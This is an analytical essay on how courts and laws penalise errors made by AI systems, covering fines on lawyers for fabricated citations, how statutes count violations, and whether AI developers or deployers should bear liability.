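Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions about AI-fabricated material. The table shows five fines imposed on lawyers during two weeks in spring 2026, and what each fine would have been under the Oregon tariff.

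| Federal court | Errors recorded | Fine | Oregon tariff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern California | 1 invented case | $1,000 | $500 |
| Eastern New York | 2 invented cases | $1,500 | $1,000 |
| Central California | 3 invented cases | $2,500 | $1,500 |
| Southern New York | 7 invented cases | $2,500 | $3,500 |
| Eastern California | 2 false quotations | $1,000 | $2,000 |

The fines clearly weren't set at a fixed amount per error, since seven invented cases drew the same fine as three. But five fines from different judges can't establish a rule, and the lawyer in the first row had also failed to answer the court.

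Courts often imposed no fine. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed Charlotin's database on 12 October 2026 and found 587 American entries involving a lawyer. Only 158 (27%) recorded a payment of more than a dollar, and the median payment was $3,000, including fee awards. Some of the other entries were orders to explain, which could still lead to a fine, but many were warnings. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which a dissenting judge counted "an astonishing number" of erroneous citations, but the majority merely reminded the lawyer to take care.

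### Thirty citations at $25 each

To see whether these fines would persuade a lawyer to check, suppose an AI system drafts a brief with 30 citations, each with a 2% chance of being false. Looking up a citation costs $25 of the lawyer's time and always reveals whether it's false, so checking the whole brief costs $750. If the lawyer doesn't check, there is a probability *q* that someone else will look up the citations after filing and find every false one.

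The 2% figure is realistic. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) had eight versions of ChatGPT draft legal documents and checked more than 8,000 of the resulting citations. The share that were invented or mismatched fell from about 25% in early models to 1.23% in the best 2024 version, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, released in late 2025.

Under the $500 per-error fine, checking one citation costs the lawyer $25 and saves an average of only $10 (0.02 × $500), even if discovery is certain. If the court instead imposes a flat $5,000 fine, the chance that at least one of the 30 citations is false is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%, so an unchecked brief costs the lawyer an average of about $2,270 × *q*, where *q* is the chance of discovery. Checking all 30 citations costs $750, so it saves money once *q* exceeds about one third.

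| Penalty | Average penalty if discovery is certain | Checking pays if *q* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| $500 per false citation | $300 | never |
| $1,000 per false citation | $600 | never |
| $5,000 flat | $2,270 | 33% |
| $3,800 per false citation | $2,280 | 33% |
| $5,000 per false citation | $3,000 | 25% |

The flat $5,000 fine gives a stronger incentive to check here than the Oregon tariff because it is ten times as large. A per-error penalty of $5,000 would be somewhat stronger still, and one of $3,800 would have the same effect as the flat fine. Whether the penalty is flat or per-error makes so little difference because the lawyer expects only 0.6 false citations, compared with twenty discovered errors in the 10,000-output example.

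Courts fine each brief or case separately, so each fine covers few citations. If a single $5,000 fine covered 100 such briefs, the lawyer would expect about 60 false citations and would have to spend $75,000 on checking to avoid the fine.

At a 2% error rate, a lawyer has to look up about 50 citations to find one false one, at a cost of $1,250. Checking is worthwhile overall only if a false citation does more harm than that. In *Williams*, the opponent's fees alone came to about $1,340 for each misused case, not counting the court's time. This figure is rough, because most of the fees were for answering an entire brief that the court then struck, but it suggests that checking is worthwhile and that a $500 penalty does not cover the harm.

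The result also depends on the AI tool's error rate and the cost of checking. At GPT-5.1's error rate, the $500 tariff would make checking worthwhile if *q* were above 76%. Cheaper checking would help more. If looking up a citation cost $2 instead of $25, the tariff would make checking worthwhile at the original 2% error rate once *q* passed 20%. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from the Free Law Project, a non-profit, for comparing AI output with court records.

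But confirming that a case exists is the easy part of checking a citation. Liu and colleagues also built an automated checker on GPT-5 and tested it on excerpts from real briefs with errors planted in them. It found 84% of the errors, but only 41% of its flags were correct, so a person would still have to review them. The checker took about 15 steps per excerpt and often ran out of steps before finishing.

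Actual fines look even weaker because lawyers may escape them. In the example, a $5,000 fine makes checking worthwhile only if a lawyer who files a false citation has at least a one-in-three chance of having to pay. If only 27% of discovered cases lead to a payment, as in Vaquill's tally, the fine is too small to make checking worthwhile, even if every false citation is discovered.

### What the fine leaves out

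A lawyer caught with false citations usually faces more than a fine. In *Ringo* and *Williams*, the court struck the brief and allowed a new one within 28 days. If the same lawyer wrote the new brief, they had to certify that they had drafted it without generative AI and had read every source. The lawyer must also answer the court's questions, redo the work, and explain to the client why it had to be redone.

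Other courts have ended the case or limited the lawyer's right to practise:

- In June 2026 the Oregon Supreme Court dismissed a petition after the plaintiffs answered its order with at least four more nonexistent cases, as Buckley (2026), in *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations*, reported. In a separate case the same day, it struck a filing and imposed a $500 fine.
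- The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit fined two lawyers $2,500 each in June 2026 and suspended them from practice before it for six months.
- A Massachusetts judge refused to let a Florida lawyer appear in a case in May 2026, partly because of a sanction in Wyoming the year before. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, cites this as evidence that an error in one place can follow a lawyer elsewhere.

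These losses can make checking worthwhile. Suppose that *q* is 50% and the tariff is $500. Checking the 30 citations costs $750 and saves only $150 in expected fines, but it is still worthwhile if being caught would cost the lawyer about $2,600 or more in other losses. The fees in *Williams* were three times that. Most of these losses arise with the first false citation and grow little with the second, so even in Oregon a lawyer faces something like a large flat penalty plus a small per-error charge. That combination works reasonably well for a single brief.

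Suspension can also affect lawyers who leave their fines unpaid. On 24 November 2026, the Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer for being dishonest about four invented cases and for other violations. According to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026), a federal court had fined her $7,500 in October 2025, and she had agreed to pay $250 a month but had paid nothing by her disciplinary hearing in March 2026.

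If the consequences of being caught are so serious, many lawyers who file false citations have probably misjudged the risk rather than decided it was worth taking. The lawyer in *Doiban* was ill, left research to staff, and did not verify what they found. By his account, the staff had copied cases from a web page that looked legitimate, and Google's AI search still lists many of them as real. A larger fine would probably have made little difference, as with Schwartz in New York, though publicity about fines may make other lawyers less trusting.

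### Have the sanctions changed behaviour?

The number of recorded cases grew quickly, but the quarterly count may now be falling. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions worldwide in Charlotin's database in December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported a total of 2,334 by 23 November 2026. The quarterly count fell from 462 to 435 and then 376 in 2026, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools.

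Neither the rise nor the fall in recorded cases shows how lawyers responded to sanctions. The number of cases depends on how many filings people draft with AI, how often the AI is wrong, how often people check its output, and how often a court notices and writes about an error. Sanctions mainly affect the checking. Suppose lawyers check more, and the share of AI-drafted filings with a false citation falls from 4% to 3%. If the number of AI-drafted filings also doubles from 10,000 to 20,000, and the chance that a court notices and writes about the error rises from 20% to 30%, recorded cases would still rise from 80 to 180. Conversely, better models could reduce the count while lawyers checked less.

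Courts also rule long after a lawyer chooses not to check the citations. The *Doiban* ruling came 16 months after the brief, so many of the cases recorded in 2026 probably began before lawyers could have known about the Oregon tariff.

Most of the American cases in Vaquill's tally, 885 of 1,492, involved people representing themselves. Such people are less likely to follow news of fines on lawyers, and they often lack access to commercial legal databases. Entries involving American lawyers rose from 207 in 2025 to 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. In Britain, Lee (2026) classified 64% of entries in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* as involving people without a lawyer, but warned that the figures do not establish who makes errors more often.

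Judges' impressions of whether fines work are mixed evidence, because judges see the lawyers whom earlier fines failed to deter but not those who read about a fine and checked their citations. In a 2025 case that Liu and colleagues quote, an Indiana federal court raised its penalty because "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct."

The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases, which are harder to recognise than invented cases. Oregon's tariff charges twice as much for these errors as for invented cases. That makes sense if they are less likely to be noticed, though the Oregon court did not give that reason. Some of this year's decline may therefore reflect errors that opponents and judges have missed.

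## How do laws count violations when one system makes thousands of errors?

A judge in Oregon can count the false citations in a lawyer's brief, but an AI system may make thousands of errors before anyone notices one. The total penalty then depends heavily on what the law counts as one violation. If the law treats the whole system as one breach, a "per violation" penalty becomes flat, as with the clinic's letters. The law can also do the opposite and count a company's single decision as a new violation each time a machine carries it out.

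### One billing system, four ways to count

Suppose a medical practice uses AI to choose the codes on 50,000 insurance claims, and the codes contain 5,000 small errors. Each error overcharges the insurer by $20, so the total harm is $100,000. The errors affect 1,000 patients. Each of them has four faulty claims, three with one error and one with two.

Checking costs 40 cents per claim, or $20,000 a round. Each round removes half of the remaining errors, as in the 10,000-output example. Two rounds are again best for society, because a third would prevent only $12,500 of harm.

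There is a 10% chance that an auditor re-examines every claim and finds every remaining error. The correct penalty is therefore $200 per error, or $1 million in total if the practice checks nothing. A regulator could also charge a larger sum for a unit larger than a single error. Under every rule in the table, the penalty for an unchecked batch is $1 million.

| Unit of violation | Violations, no checking | Violations after two rounds | Penalty for each | Rounds the practice does |
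|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 5,000 | 1,250 | $200 | 2 |
| Claim | 4,000 | about 1,190 | $250 | 2 |
| Patient | 1,000 | about 760 | $1,000 | 0 |
| System | 1 | 1 | $1 million | 0 |

Counting claims works nearly as well as counting errors, because most faulty claims contain only one error. Counting patients works badly, because a patient still counts until all five errors are gone. Two rounds of checking remove three-quarters of the errors but clear only a quarter of the patients. The practice does no checking if the penalty is below about $1,105 per patient, and four rounds if it is above that. A flat penalty causes the same jump on a larger scale.

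Even ten rounds of checking would leave about five errors, so if the law counts the whole system as one violation, the practice would still owe the full $1 million after an audit.

The choice of unit matters less if all the errors have one cause. Suppose one wrong instruction to the AI produced all 5,000 errors, and finding and correcting it would cost $30,000. The correction would save the practice an expected $100,000 under any of the four rules, so the practice would pay for it.

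### Medicare bills

The US False Claims Act counts violations by the number of false claims. Anyone who knowingly submits a false claim to the federal government owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. The federal appeals decision *Yates v. Pinellas Hematology & Oncology, P.A.* (Eleventh Circuit, 2021) shows how much the two amounts can differ.

A Florida cancer practice bought a second office in 2015 but did not have the certificate it needed to run laboratory tests there. Medicare rejected its bills for the tests. Staff resubmitted the bills with the main office's certificate number, and when Medicare rejected those too, they also changed the address. A jury found 214 false claims. Medicare had paid 64 of them, totaling $755.54. Tripling that gave $2,266.62, and the minimum penalty of $5,500 per claim added $1,177,000.

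The practice objected that 21 of the claims were duplicates, but the court replied that each submission was a separate request for payment. An AI agent that edits and resubmits rejected bills could therefore turn one error into several violations.

The penalties were about 1,560 times what Medicare had paid. Under the formula *h*/*q*, that would be right if only one false claim in 1,560 were detected and the payments were the only harm. The court viewed harm more broadly, because fraud also makes Medicare harder to run and weakens public confidence in government.

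By the time of the ruling, inflation adjustments had raised the penalty to between $11,665 and $23,331 per claim. At the lower figure, the 4,000 faulty claims in the billing example would cost $46.7 million. If the practice owed that for honest mistakes, it would do eight rounds of checking, spending $160,000 to prevent less than $100,000 of harm.

But the Act covers only knowingly false claims, which include those made with reckless disregard for the truth. The falsehood must also be material, meaning it could influence the government's decision to pay, so some small coding errors would probably not qualify. The practice therefore needs to check enough that a jury would not call it reckless, but it gains little by checking more. It also has a reason to act on the findings of any audit, because if it ignored them, a jury could easily conclude that it knew about later errors of the same kind.

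The per-claim penalty also affects how likely violations are to be discovered, because the whistleblower's reward grows with the number of claims. Michele Yates, the billing manager, brought the case on the government's behalf and received 30% of the award, or about $354,000. Her share of the $755.54 alone would have been $227. An employee who sees an AI system's errors every day is better placed to report them than any outside auditor.

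### Fingerprint scans

Illinois requires companies to get written consent before they collect a person's fingerprints or other biometric data. Under *740 ILCS 14/20*, people can recover $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if those are larger.

The restaurant chain White Castle had employees scan their fingerprints to open their pay stubs and use its computers. According to one manager's complaint, the company did not ask for consent until 2018, ten years after Illinois's biometric privacy law took effect. In *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc.* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held 4–3 that every scan was a separate violation, as was every transmission to the outside company that verified the scans. White Castle estimated that damages for up to 9,500 current and former employees could exceed $17 billion, or about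 $1.8 million per person.

The majority relied mainly on the wording of the law, but it also quoted a federal court's warning that companies would have "little incentive to course correct" if later violations cost them nothing. The dissenting justices argued that an employee loses control of a fingerprint only once, and that later scans do no further harm because they compare the finger with a copy the company already has. The National Law Review reported that when the court refused to rehear the case, three justices warned that counting each scan as a violation threatened the survival of businesses in Illinois.

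Both sides had a point about incentives. A $1,000 penalty is far too high for a scan that does almost no additional harm. But if later scans carry no penalty, an employer that has already scanned its whole staff without consent does not reduce the damages it owes by asking for consent now.

The legislature sided with the dissenters in August 2024. Repeatedly collecting the same fingerprint by the same method now counts as one violation with at most one recovery, as does repeatedly disclosing it to the same recipient. For 9,500 employees, the maximum for collection would be $47.5 million at the higher rate, and disclosure might add a second recovery per employee.

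The law still gives companies a reason to get consent from new employees. For existing employees, the remaining incentives are court orders and the risk that a judge will see continued scanning as reckless, which raises the penalty from $1,000 to $5,000. A small penalty for each further day of scanning without consent would have kept more of the incentive to stop, much as daily fines in Chongqing did for polluting factories.

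Many cases were already pending when the 2024 BIPA amendment took effect (Duffy, Ortiz and Moore, *Steps For Employers After 7th Circ. BIPA Retroactivity Ruling*, 2026). On 1 April 2026, the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit held in *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Co.* that the amendment's limit on damages applies to those cases too, reasoning that the amendment changed the remedy but not companies' duties. The ruling eliminates per-scan damages in federal cases within that circuit (Sidley, *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively*, 2026).

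The ruling can't change how those employers behaved years ago. It may affect how much companies now spend on complying with other laws, if they come to expect legislators to reduce any total penalty that gets large enough.

### Calls, purchases and records

US telephone-consumer law is clearer that each unlawful call counts as one violation. ViSalus, which sold weight-loss products, used prerecorded calls to try to win back people who had lost interest. A jury found that it had made 1,850,440 unlawful calls, according to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Wakefield v ViSalus* (2022). At the minimum of $500 per call, the damages came to $925,220,000.

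Counting each call as a separate violation makes more sense than counting each fingerprint scan, because every call disturbs someone again. It also gives a company that discovers the problem after a million calls a strong reason to stop.

Other laws leave courts to choose the unit:

- New York's consumer protection law could mean one award per purchase or one per person. The judge in a case about misleading advertising admitted that the question had no clear answer, according to Jenner & Block's *Montera v. Premier Nutrition Corporation*, and chose purchases.
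- The federal law on drivers' records sets damages of $2,500 but does not say "per violation". In a case summarised by Midpage, a woman sought $252,500 for 101 violations. The courts awarded $2,500, and the appeals court treated anything above that as a matter for the trial judge's discretion.
- Copyright law counts works. As *Mountainous Awards for Molehill Infringements*, a law review note, points out, a person can now infringe a great many works in a single act, and the awards often far exceed the copyright owners' losses.

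If it is unclear what counts as one violation, a deployer cannot work out how much checking is worthwhile. In the billing example, a practice that expected a court to charge $200 for each error would do two rounds of checking. If it thought there was an even chance that the court would instead charge a single $200 for the whole system, its expected penalty per error would fall to about $100, and it would do one round.

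### How large can the total be?

The US Constitution limits these totals in two ways. The Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines covers payments to the government that serve at least partly as punishment. The guarantee of due process limits damages paid to private people.

In *Yates*, the Eleventh Circuit held that the first limit applies even when a private person sues on the government's behalf. A fine is unconstitutional if it is "grossly disproportional" to the gravity of the offence. The judges considered whether the law was aimed at offenders like the practice, how the penalty compared with others Congress had authorised, and how much harm the fraud had done. They also gave weight to deterrence. They upheld the award, which they strongly presumed to be valid because the trial judge had imposed the minimum Congress allowed.

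The parties disagreed about whether to judge the fine claim by claim or as a total. The judges thought the choice made no difference in this case, because the fine was the lowest possible either way and its size reflected 214 separate false claims. That reasoning offers little protection to a deployer whose AI system has submitted thousands of false claims, if a jury finds that the deployer knew they were false.

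Judge Kevin Newsom agreed with the result but found the presumption odd because it in effect lets Congress both set the fine and decide whether it is excessive. He compared this to "letting the driver set the speed limit." In a separate opinion, he argued that the history of the Eighth Amendment also requires courts to ask whether an offender can pay, as some other federal appeals courts do. An offender's wealth would then limit the fine legally as well as practically.

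Due process may offer more protection against very large totals, but courts disagree about how much. ViSalus accepted that $500 per call was lawful and challenged only the total. The trial court rejected its argument in 2020, although the Eighth Circuit appeals court had recently ruled against such a total in another case, JD Supra reported. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit vacated the award and told the trial court to decide whether the total was so "severe and oppressive" that it violated due process and, if so, how far to reduce it. But the judges added that such challenges would rarely succeed, according to another account on JD Supra. *Questions Persist After Ruling Skirts $925M TCPA Award Issue* (Klotz, 2024) reports that a later ruling in the case avoided the question.

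The Illinois court avoided the constitutional problem in *Cothron* by noting that under the biometric law a person "may" recover damages, so a trial judge can award less than the full amount. A judge could compensate the employees and deter future violations without destroying the business. A few months earlier, a judge in a case against the railway company BNSF had awarded $228 million by multiplying the number of violations by $5,000. That award was overturned after *Cothron*, as the law firm Tucker Ellis explains.

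The way a judge reduces a total penalty affects deployers' incentives. If a court cut the ViSalus award by 90% because $500 per call was too much, callers would still expect to pay $50 for each further call. If the court instead picked a round total the company could survive, that total would act as a cap, even though the statute has none.

Some laws cap damages in advance. Olshan's *TCPA Judgment of $925 Million Reversed over Fairness Considerations* contrasts telephone-consumer law, which has no cap on the total, with debt-collection law. Debt-collection law allows an individual up to $1,000 and limits the extra damages for everyone else in a class action to $500,000 or 1% of the collector's net worth, whichever is less. At $1,000 each, 500 people would reach the limit. A collector whose AI system sends unlawful letters to 50,000 people would owe no more of these class damages than one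 that reaches 500, although it would still owe for any actual losses.

### What AI laws count

Laws written for AI mostly count a company's breaches of duty and generally don't penalize ordinary, unintended errors in output. The False Claims Act therefore still covers the false Medicare bill in an American practice. The table gives the main penalty amounts in five of these AI laws as originally passed.

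| Law | What it counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024), Article 99 | A breach of a duty | For most duties, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (2025) | A prohibited use, and each day that it continues | $10,000 to $12,000 if the company can cure it, $80,000 to $200,000 if not, and $2,000 to $40,000 a day |
| Colorado SB 24-205 (2024) | Each consumer or transaction | Up to $20,000 |
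| California SB 53 (2025) | A breach of a safety or reporting duty | Up to $1 million |
| California SB 942 (2024) | A breach of a labelling duty, and each day that it continues | $5,000 |

Colorado's legislature postponed its AI law to 30 June 2026 and continued to debate changes, so the original terms show how such a law counts violations but may not determine what a company in Colorado owes today. California also postponed SB 942, to August 2026. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which makes the status of all these laws less certain.

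Article 99 of the EU AI Act limits fines to a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones. A deployer with a turnover of €2 billion could owe up to €60 million for neglecting its oversight duties, and a small firm with a turnover of €5 million could owe up to €150,000. For prohibited uses of AI, the limits are €35 million or 7% of turnover. Because the maximum rises with turnover, it still matters to a large deployer, unlike a flat penalty.

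The Act sets no fixed fine per error. Authorities must consider how many people a breach affected and how much damage it did, so 5,000 errors may lead to a larger fine than 50, but they decide the amount. Using similar discretion around 1980, the US Federal Trade Commission set penalties that rose far more slowly than companies' sales. The Act will probably reward checking procedures that satisfy an inspector, and for most high-risk uses only from December 2027.

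The Texas law forbids a short list of uses, such as building or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage self-harm. The list does not include careless billing errors. The state's attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, and a company that discovers its own violation through testing has a defence. The law therefore avoids punishing companies for checking their systems, but it gives them little reason to check for unintended mistakes.

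Colorado's original law comes closest to a penalty that grows with the number of people affected. It required deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and health care. The penalty came from the state's consumer protection law, which treats each consumer or transaction as a separate violation. A lender that failed to take reasonable care over 5,000 applicants could have owed up to $100 million, but would have owed nothing if it had met the standard. Deployers therefore had a reason to meet the standard and, if they fell short, to harm as few applicants as possible.

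The two California laws apply to companies that build AI systems. SB 53 requires the developers it covers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. SB 942 requires the makers of widely used generative AI to provide ways to identify its output. Counting each day as a violation gives a company without such a tool a reason to release one quickly, but it doesn't give deployers a reason to read what the AI wrote.

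## Should the developer or the deployer pay?

Most of the penalties discussed so far fall on the deployer, who can catch an AI system's errors but can't stop the system from making them. The developer can reduce errors at the source. In the 10,000-output example, the AI gets 2% of outputs wrong, and a deployer facing a $1,000 per-error penalty does two rounds of checking and lets 50 errors through. If the developer halved the error rate to 1%, the deployer would do only one round, because a second would catch just 25 errors. The deployer would save $4,000 of checking, but 50 errors would still reach the public.

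A penalty on one party therefore affects what the other does. The deployer has no reason to check the output if only the developer pays. If only the deployer pays, the developer gains from improving the system only when customers can see the improvement and will pay more for it. Suppose 1,000 such deployers use the system, and halving the error rate costs the developer $1 million, or $1,000 per deployer.

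| Who pays the $1,000 per discovered error | Error rate | Rounds of checking | Improvement, checking and harm, per deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer, who can't see the improvement | 2% | 2 | $13,000 |
| Developer | 1% | 0 | $11,000 |
| Deployer, who can see the improvement | 1% | 1 | $10,000 |

Charging the developer is better than charging deployers who can't judge quality, as long as the improvement costs less than $3,000 per deployer. Above that, the loss of checking by deployers outweighs the benefit of the improvement.

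### A developer whose effort customers can't see

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, analyse this trade-off for an expert who makes one decision, such as a doctor considering surgery. The safe option is worth nothing and harms nobody. The risky option is worth *V* to the expert, but in bad circumstances it does a larger harm *H* to someone else and costs the expert *d* in reputation. The model has four steps:

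1. The developer decides how much to invest in reliability and sets a price. Customers know the technology's baseline reliability but can't see the investment.
2. The expert decides whether to buy the AI. When the AI is reliable, its recommendation is right. When it hallucinates, its recommendation is random and so is right half the time.
3. The expert can pay *k* to check the recommendation, which exposes a hallucination with probability *m*.
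4. The expert chooses an option. If harm follows, the liable party pays *H*.

In the paper's main example, *V* is 4, *H* is 20, *d* is 4, *k* is 0.2 and *m* is 80%, and circumstances are bad 30% of the time. Without good advice, the risky option is not worth taking.

Under *operator liability*, the expert pays for the harm and so has the right incentive to check. With these numbers, the expert ignores an AI that is less than about 14% reliable, checks one between 14% and 89%, and follows a more reliable one without checking. But the developer invests nothing in improving the AI, because it doesn't pay for harm and can't charge more for an improvement that customers can't see.

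Under *developer liability*, the developer pays if the expert followed the AI's recommendation. The developer invests in reliability until a little more costs as much as the liability it avoids. Per unit of reliability, that liability is 0.3 × 20 ÷ 2 = 3 if the expert doesn't check, but only 0.6 if the expert checks and catches 80% of hallucinations. Better checking can therefore lead the developer to build a less accurate AI. In this illustration, the expert never checks under developer liability, because the gain of 4 from not checking exceeds the average reputational loss of 1.2.

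The next table applies the paper's formulas to four baselines. The values are net of harm and all costs.

| Baseline reliability | Operator liability | Developer liability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | AI not used, value 0 | AI not used, value 0 |
| 50% | Checked, 50% reliable, value 1.12 | Unchecked, 63% reliable, value 0.99 |
| 80% | Checked, 80% reliable, value 2.04 | Unchecked, 89% reliable, value 2.19 |
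| 90% | Unchecked, 90% reliable, value 2.36 | Unchecked, 98% reliable, value 2.60 |

Operator liability can be better than developer liability only where it leads to checking. Where it doesn't, developer liability at least adds investment. Checking prevents less harm as the technology improves. In this illustration, developer liability becomes better at a baseline of about 65%, well before the expert would stop checking under operator liability.

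De Chiara and colleagues also consider a conditional rule, under which the developer pays for harm if the expert checked the AI's output and the expert pays if they didn't. This encourages too much checking. In the illustration, the expert would check an AI that is up to 95% reliable. If courts could verify that the expert checked but not what they found, the expert would check only to make the developer pay, and would take the risky option even after finding a hallucination. Once the AI is good enough that the expert stops checking, the developer no longer pays for harm and has no reason to invest.

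The case for developer liability depends heavily on the assumption that customers can't see how much the developer has invested in quality. If they could, deployer liability would lead to both the right investment and the right amount of checking. A deployer with thousands of outputs can measure quality fairly well. If it carefully checked 500 drafts, it would expect to find ten errors at a 2% error rate and 25 at a 5% rate. A surgeon who uses an AI tool a few times a year sees too few outputs to do this. Even the large deployer learns the error rate only after trying the system, and it may miss omissions.

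### Splitting the bill

If the developer and deployer share the penalty, each has some incentive to prevent errors, but less than if it paid the whole penalty. In the 10,000-output example, the second round of checking costs $4,000 and prevents $5,000 of harm, so the deployer does it only if it pays for at least 80% of the harm. If it pays for half, it does one round, and if it pays for less than 40%, it does none.

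This fits the general result from Catalini and colleagues for deployers who bear only part of the harm. In their model, part of the benefit of one firm's checking goes to other deployers, who can use the tools and knowledge it produces. Catalini and colleagues also expect careful suppliers to lose business if buyers can't tell checked from unchecked work, since unchecked work is cheaper.

### One defect, thousands of errors

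One defect in a model can produce the same error for thousands of deployers. Two extreme cases show how this affects the penalty for an unchecked batch of 10,000 outputs. In the first, each output independently has a 2% chance of being wrong. In the second, there is a 2% chance that a defect makes every output wrong, and otherwise all are correct.

| | Independent errors | Perfectly correlated errors |
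|---|---|---|
| Expected discovered errors | 20 | 20 |
| Expected bill at $1,000 per error | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Standard deviation of that bill | about $4,500 | about $140,000 |
| Chance of owing a flat penalty | almost 100% | 2% |

The expected per-error bill is the same whether or not errors are correlated, but when they are, the deployer usually owes nothing and occasionally owes about $1 million. Many deployers could not pay that, so limited assets reduce the incentive to check output by more when errors are correlated.

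When errors are correlated, a flat penalty of $33,000 costs the deployer only $660 on average, but halving the chance of the defect halves that cost. A flat penalty of $1 million would give the same incentive to prevent the defect as the per-error penalty. If errors were independent, though, the deployer would almost certainly have to pay the $1 million.

A defect that ruins every output is easy to find. Reading ten letters costs $4, and a reader who spots each error half the time would miss the defect in only about one in 1,000 batches. A more realistic defect might make the AI misread one unit of measurement, which would affect a few letters at every clinic. Staff at each clinic would see what looked like scattered mistakes, and only someone comparing clinics would see the pattern.

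Using AI to check AI may not help. Catalini and colleagues warn that a checker with the same blind spots as the system it checks can make output look better verified while more errors get through. Shared models can also make errors harder to prove. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, the chance of proving an error falls from 85% to about 60% if the checker misses 30% of errors because it shares a base model with the system that made them.

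Suppose a defect causes 200 errors at each of 1,000 deployers, and the developer could fix it for $1 million. If every deployer does two rounds of checking, they spend $8 million in total, and the errors that escape do $5 million of harm. The defect costs society $13 million, but no single deployer would gain more than $13,000 from the repair. Charging the developer for each escaped error might not lead to a repair either if deployers check less when output improves, as in the example where 50 errors escaped at both error rates.

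One alternative is to charge deployers per error and the developer per defect. The developer's charge would be $13 million, which includes the cost of the checking the defect made necessary. It would need little or no multiplier if someone pooled reports from different deployers, because a defect that has caused thousands of discovered errors is hard to miss. A fixed sum per defect would not work as well, since a developer would pay the same for a defect that affects one clinic as for one that affects a thousand.

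Charging both parties in full also has a drawback when a defect is too expensive to fix. Two rounds of checking and the expected penalties already cost deployers $1.30 per letter. If the developer passed on its $13 million charge, each letter would cost another $1.30, and deployers would stop sending some letters that were worth sending. A court could excuse the developer for defects that were not worth fixing, but it would have to know what a repair would have cost.

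### Contracts that move the bill

Developers and deployers can change who ultimately pays by agreeing to an *indemnity*, in which one promises to cover the other's losses. De Chiara and colleagues cite Microsoft's 2023 promise to protect paying customers who were sued for copyright infringement over material its AI generated. They suggest that such a promise can attract customers and commit the developer to making the product safer.

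If the developer fully indemnifies the deployer, the deployer has no reason to check. The effect of a partial indemnity depends on who pays first. If the developer covers the first $10,000 of penalties in the 10,000-output example, the deployer does one round of checking. If the deployer pays the first $10,000 and the developer covers the rest, the deployer does no checking, the same result as under a legal cap of $10,000.

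The developer and the deployer could in principle agree on terms that reward both checking and investment. De Chiara and colleagues doubt that such contracts are practical, because it is hard to prove how carefully someone checked. A contract that limits the developer's liability may also leave it with little reason to improve the system, whatever the law says about who should pay.

Another kind of contract makes the developer pay a multiple of the loss for each proven error. In the 10,000-output example, the right multiple is ten. American courts generally won't enforce a payment larger than compensation for the loss. English courts may if the clause protects a legitimate interest and the payment is not out of all proportion to it.

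*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* models how large a multiple of the loss courts will enforce as a penalty. The legitimate interest it considers is the customer's assurance that the provider keeps people who can take over when the AI fails. In the model, a larger penalty provides that assurance only if customers expect courts to enforce it, and courts enforce it only if it provides the assurance. For England, the model has two stable outcomes. Courts enforce either four times the loss or just the loss itself, both far below ten times. If customers expect courts to enforce less than 1.77 times the loss, their expectations keep falling until they reach the loss itself.

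Insurance matters in this model because a promise is worth only what the provider can pay. If providers lost cover and could credibly promise only 1.5 times the loss for three periods, expectations would fall below the tipping point and stay low after cover returned. After only one such period, expectations would recover. These figures come from calibration rather than estimates of how courts behave, and the paper's author, Andreas Bauer, knows of no court that has recognised this interest. Bauer also declares a business interest, as the founder and managing director of a compliance advisory firm and the publisher of a practitioner book that draws on this research.

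### Insurance and the 2026 exclusions

Insurance can weaken a deployer's incentive in the same way as an indemnity. Under a policy with a *deductible*, the policyholder pays the first part of each claim and the insurer pays the rest. The effect on checking depends on what the policy counts as one occurrence. If each error is an occurrence with a $500 deductible, the deployer in effect faces a $500 per-error penalty and does one round of checking. If all the errors from one AI system are a single occurrence with a $10,000 deductible, the deployer does no checking unless its premium rises steeply enough with its errors. Insurance covers compensation more often than fines, so the problem is greatest where what the deployer owes is damages to victims.

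Correlated errors give insurers a reason to be cautious, because one defect could lead to claims from thousands of policyholders at once. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording they can use to exclude generative AI from general liability policies, according to *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* (Recamara, 2026). By August, there were 2,369 records of such exclusions in force, and the regulated standard market offered no replacement product, according to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026). *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are also spreading through professional liability policies, which are more relevant to mistakes in a clinic's letters or a lawyer's brief.

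An exclusion leaves the deployer to pay the full amount itself. A deployer that can afford to pay has a stronger reason to check AI output, but one with few assets may leave its victims without compensation. It may also be unclear which errors an exclusion covers. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the phrase in the paper's title. If a nurse rewrites half of an AI draft and the letter contains a wrong dose, the insurer and the clinic could easily disagree about whether the error arose out of AI.

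### Where the law puts the bill

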